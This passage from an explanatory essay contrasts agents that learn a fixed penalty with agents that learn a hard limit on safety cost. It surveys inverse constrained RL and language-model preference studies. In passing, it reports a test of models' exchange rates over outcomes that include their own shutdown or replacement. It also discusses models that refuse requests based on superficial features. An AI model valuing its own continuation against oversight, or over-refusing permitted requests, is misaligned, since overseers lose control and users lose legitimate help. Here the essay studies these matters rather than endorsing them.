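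After the zone widens, the frozen policy has the highest return of the three and is the only one that exceeds the original limit. A manager who looked only at deliveries would not notice the change.

### Other explanations for the same result

The difference between a quarter and a half is easy to detect but harder to interpret. In 100 trips, a fixed-limit agent that chooses at random would take the middle route about 25 times, and the frozen policy would take it about 50 times, give or take 4 or 5 in each case.

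The robot may not know that the zone is wider. A fixed-limit agent that still believes the middle route costs 2 will take it on half of its trips, just as a frozen policy would. The tester should therefore let the robot experience the new zone, or tell it the new cost, before counting its trips.

A robot that always takes the safe route after the change may also lack a price and simply avoid anything unfamiliar. To check, the tester can restore the original zone and raise the return of the middle route from 10 to 12. The fixed-price agent scores that route at 6 and takes it every time, at a cost of 2. The fixed-limit agent still takes it on half of its trips, and the robot that avoids anything unfamiliar stays on the safe route.

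The two tests together cannot exclude a price on exceeding the limit. The agent described earlier, which ignores cost up to 1 and deducts 5 for every unit above that, would look like a fixed-limit agent in both tests. An extra unit of cost gains 1.5 in the widened zone and 4 when the middle route returns 12, both less than 5.

The announcement, unlike the widened zone, can distinguish an agent that has adopted the limit of 1 as its own from one that keeps to whatever limit it is given. Both would cut their use of the middle route to a quarter when the zone widens, but only the second would respond to the new limit.

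An agent may also ignore an announcement because it never learned what the number means. The agents in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* can receive a new limit through their budget input, but training records collected under a single budget do not show how to behave when the budget starts small. Agents trained on records that each had a randomly drawn budget earned more reward at lower cost in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah, two of the five test environments. An agent trained under only one limit could therefore fail the announcement test without having a price.

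### Penalties and limits in new environments

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles the widened-zone test. It compares two ways of learning about safety from an expert's behaviour. One learns a penalty and adds it to the reward, which produces something like a fixed-price agent. The other learns a constraint that the new agent must obey.

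They explain the difference with two paths. The expert can earn 2 on a path through an unsafe spot or 1 on a path around it, and goes around. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe spot would explain this choice, because it reduces the first path's value to 0.5. Suppose that in another environment the first path earns 2.5 and the second only 0.5. With the penalty, the first path is worth 1, so an agent that learned the penalty goes through the unsafe spot, while one that learned that the spot is forbidden still goes around. Yue and colleagues prove more generally that the penalty fails if the new environment makes the unsafe action more attractive, relative to the alternatives, by more than the margin the penalty had created.

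Both methods were then tested on four grids in which an agent has to reach a target without entering forbidden squares. In the original grids, 5% of the agent's moves were random and the target was worth 1. In the new ones, 10% of moves were random and the target was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid. Agents with a learned penalty entered forbidden squares in the new grids. As agents with a learned constraint trained, their constraint cost fell to zero and their reward rose to the expert's level.

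These changes put the penalty method at a disadvantage, since a penalty fitted to a reward of 1 is unlikely to deter an agent that can earn 15. Yue and colleagues built the penalty or the constraint into each agent, so they knew in advance which one it had. Their experiment confirms that the two lead to different behaviour in a new environment, but it doesn't show which one an ordinary trained network would learn.

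The penalty has a practical advantage. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the data needed to learn it is lower than their bound for a limit by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.9, that factor is 100.

Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee applies only to constraints that forbid something outright. The three-route robot's limit allows some cost on average, so the robot may sometimes enter any part of the zone, and the guarantee doesn't hold. They argue that even with limits like this, a learned cost function works better than a learned penalty when rewards change.

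### Inferring a limit from demonstrations

This work belongs to inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the field's task as using records of expert agents' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they follow. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward, but researchers here assume they know the reward and infer what else restricts the agent, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

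Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose three routes are equally rewarding and a robot makes 20 trips without taking the third. If it chose freely, the probability of this would be about 3 in 10,000. If a constraint ruled out the third route, the probability would be 1, so a constraint explains the trips much better. Scobee and Sastry tried their method on simulated agents and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

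Nobody can list every possible constraint on a robot that moves continuously. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, start with a guess about which behaviour incurs cost. They use dual ascent to train a learner to earn as much reward as possible while incurring no more cost than the expert. Then they revise the guess to assign more cost to what the learner does and less to what the expert does, and train the learner again. Over many rounds, the guess comes to forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert avoids.

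Kim and colleagues used simulated four-legged robots as experts. One had a speed limit of 0.75, and another had to stay on one side of a line. When they considered only constraints linear in speed or position, their method recovered both limits.

These experts were trained with a Lagrange multiplier, so a limit can be recovered from the behaviour of an agent trained this way. But the method assumes that a limit exists. An expert that had learned a suitable fixed penalty could have given much the same demonstrations, and the method would have attributed a limit to it too.

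### When inferring a reward is enough

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this procedure needs a multiplier. In the learner's reward, λ appears only multiplied by the cost function, so a method that can freely scale its cost estimate can learn the product directly. For instance, a multiplier of 3 on a cost of 1 has the same effect as a multiplier of 1 on a cost of 3. Hugessen and colleagues prove that, under this condition, inferring a constraint is equivalent to inferring a reward.

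They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. They trained each method five times on each robot and measured how much reward it earned before its first violation and how often it broke the constraint. Their simple version of reward inference broke the constraint less often than the standard multiplier method on three of four summary statistics. With some changes to stabilize training, it also earned more reward on all four. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods used different learning algorithms and results varied a lot between runs. But it gives little reason to think the multiplier is needed to imitate a safe expert on one task.

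A reward inferred from safe behaviour can still permit unsafe behaviour. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that in some problems every reward that explains a safe expert also has an unsafe optimal policy. The three-route robot is an example, because any reward that makes its even split optimal must leave the safe and middle routes tied.

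Hugessen and colleagues also say that anyone who transfers the learned constraint to a new task needs a new multiplier to scale it, because λ* changes with the task.

### What several tasks add

A price and a limit therefore lead to different behaviour across several tasks. Suppose the robot works on two contracts under a limit of 1, with the original zone. The safe route returns 4 on both contracts, while the middle route returns 10 on one and 7 on the other. An observer sees the robot split its trips evenly between the two routes on both contracts.

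A penalty makes an even split optimal only if it makes the two routes equally good. This requires a penalty of 6 per trip on the middle route under the first contract and 3 under the second, so no single penalty explains both splits, but a limit of 1 does. An agent with a fixed price of 3 per unit of cost would have taken the safe route on every trip under the second contract.

Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. When two experts follow the same limits on different tasks, there may be no single penalty that explains both experts' behaviour, even if the observer knows their rewards. Kim and colleagues avoid the difficulty by learning one cost function for all tasks and a separate multiplier for each. A tester could use the same approach. If an agent's choices on many tasks fit one limit but require a different penalty for each task, this is a good reason to attribute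 the limit to the agent.

Observing an expert on several tasks also helps to find out what a constraint covers. With only one task, an observer cannot easily tell whether the expert avoids a place because it is forbidden or because the expert has no reason to go there. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proposed learning constraints shared across tasks. For example, an autonomous car has to avoid the scene of an accident whatever its destination.

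Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls the robot could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Their method, given demonstrations of one task, inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Inferring a separate map from each task and combining the ten maps didn't work either. A single map trained on all ten tasks at once approximately matched the real walls.

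Identifying a constraint completely would take far more. Kim and colleagues show that it requires as many sufficiently different optimal experts as there are combinations of situation and action. A maze with 100 squares and four possible moves would need 400. Each expert must also have something to gain from breaking the constraint. Kim and colleagues consider this too ambitious, and instead prove that a constraint learned from enough tasks will usually be safe on similar new ones.

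Later methods also rely on the expert having something to gain. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) infers constraints from safe demonstrations using the conditions that hold at any constrained optimum. One of these is that the multiplier is zero unless the expert is at the limit. An expert who doesn't reach the limit therefore gives little information about where it lies.

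### What behaviour leaves undetermined

More observations of the same kind do not always help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same policy in an environment, they also produce the same data, so no method can tell them apart from that data alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves how much about the reward remains undetermined when the agent's choices are slightly random. Changing the reward in situations the agent never reaches does not affect its behaviour in that environment. Neither does adding amounts that cancel out, such as 5 points for entering a loading bay and a deduction of 5 for leaving it.

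For the same reason, the robot's ordinary trips show only that whatever keeps it off the fast route is strong enough at a return of 18. A tester can find out what the robot would do at a return of 40 only by offering that return.

An inferred limit can also differ systematically from the real one. A careful driver avoids going over a cliff, but she also avoids any combination of speed and position from which she could no longer stop in time. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers this larger set of situations instead of the failures themselves. Better brakes would shrink this set, and if she then drove faster near the edge, an observer would infer a looser limit even though her aim of staying on the road had not changed. A tester who finds that an agent's apparent limit changes between environments should therefore check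 what the agent can physically do in each one before concluding that it has a price.

Testers can at least choose informative cases. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that keeps several estimates of a constraint based on the demonstrations so far, then chooses starting points and goals for new demonstrations that should reduce the uncertainty. Testers could similarly search for buildings in which a price and a limit predict different routes.

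### Exchange rates in language models

With language models, researchers can ask for choices directly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted a utility to each outcome so that a larger difference in utility meant a more consistent choice. Some outcomes were quantities of a good, such as a number of lives in a particular country. For each good, they fitted a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity:

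U(N) = a ln N + b.

The number a measures how strongly the model responds to quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. Quantities of two goods are an even exchange if they have the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. About ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life.

An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a weak preference. If two goods have the same a, the rate is the exponential of the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.69, the rate is 2 to 1 when a is 1, but about 10 to 1 when a is 0.3. A model that slightly prefers one country and hardly distinguishes between 10 lives and 100 will therefore seem to have an extreme exchange rate.

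The curve also assumes that enough of one good always makes up for losing another, and a limit rules this out. If a model refused all exchanges beyond a certain point, the method would still fit a curve to its choices, though poorly. To find a limit, one would have to examine the choices themselves for a point past which better offers make no difference.

In a 2024 study closer to the robot's problem, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had language models play a game whose stated goal was to score as many points as possible. In some versions, they told the model that the highest-scoring option would also cause it pain. In others, they told it that a lower-scoring option would give it pleasure. They varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure.

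Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one clear trade-off, in which most of their answers switched from maximizing points to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once its intensity passed some threshold. Llama 3.1 405B changed its answers more gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, but mostly chose points over pleasure.

A threshold could result from a price, where the model gives up points once the pain outweighs them, or from a limit, where it refuses any pain above a certain intensity. Increasing the number of points could distinguish the two, because the threshold should rise if it reflects a price and stay the same if it reflects a limit. The behaviour of Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 fits either a limit of zero or a price higher than the points on offer. Since the pain was only stipulated, any of these models may also have been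 choosing as a character in a story would.

### Whether the answers are stable

Critics doubt that such answers reveal anything as stable as a price. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers reduces this bias, but a model that always picks the first option then looks the same as one that is indifferent. Wording and format also matter. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how they tested leading models' cultural preferences could greatly affect the results.

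*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) challenges the conclusions of Mazeika and colleagues more directly. It reports that a model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which people use it. It also describes a test of exchange rates that covers 50 outcomes in six domains, including the model's own shutdown or replacement, and fits a separate set of utilities for each context. If a rate belongs to the model, it should be roughly the same in every context.

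People's survey answers also depend on wording, and we still credit people with valuations, so small shifts in a model's answers are weak evidence that it has no prices. A reversal in the order of preference is stronger evidence, because then there is no single rate for the different answers to approximate. Context can also change what a sensible answer would be. For example, a model that helps to allocate one country's health budget might reasonably favour that country's residents without valuing other lives less.

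None of these studies compares models trained with different multipliers, so the exchange rates they report are not evidence of how a multiplier affects the trained model. Researchers could test this directly with Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful while keeping expected harm under a limit. They could train several copies under different limits and record the final λ for each. Using the same scoring networks as in training, they could then measure how much more helpful a response must be for each copy to favour it despite an extra unit of harm. If the copies had learned their multipliers as exchange rates, the extra helpfulness needed would be about ten times as great for a copy with a final λ of 5 as for one with a final λ of 0.5.

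Greater caution in the first copy would not be enough to show that it had learned a price, since a stricter limit could also teach a model to refuse more kinds of request. The researchers would need to test the copies on unfamiliar requests in which the harm stays the same and the benefit grows. A copy with a price should start to help once the benefit is large enough, and copies with different multipliers should start at different levels of benefit. A copy that had only learned to refuse certain kinds of request should keep refusing, or respond to superficial features such as particular words.

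A fixed limit would be harder to identify in a language model than in the robot. The limit in Safe RLHF applies to average harm over many requests. If dangerous requests became ten times as common after training, a fixed-limit model would have to be stricter with each of them to keep the average within the limit. But a model that processes one conversation at a time cannot detect this change. Researchers would have to state the new mix of requests and the limit in its instructions, after checking that the model can work out how these should affect its answers.
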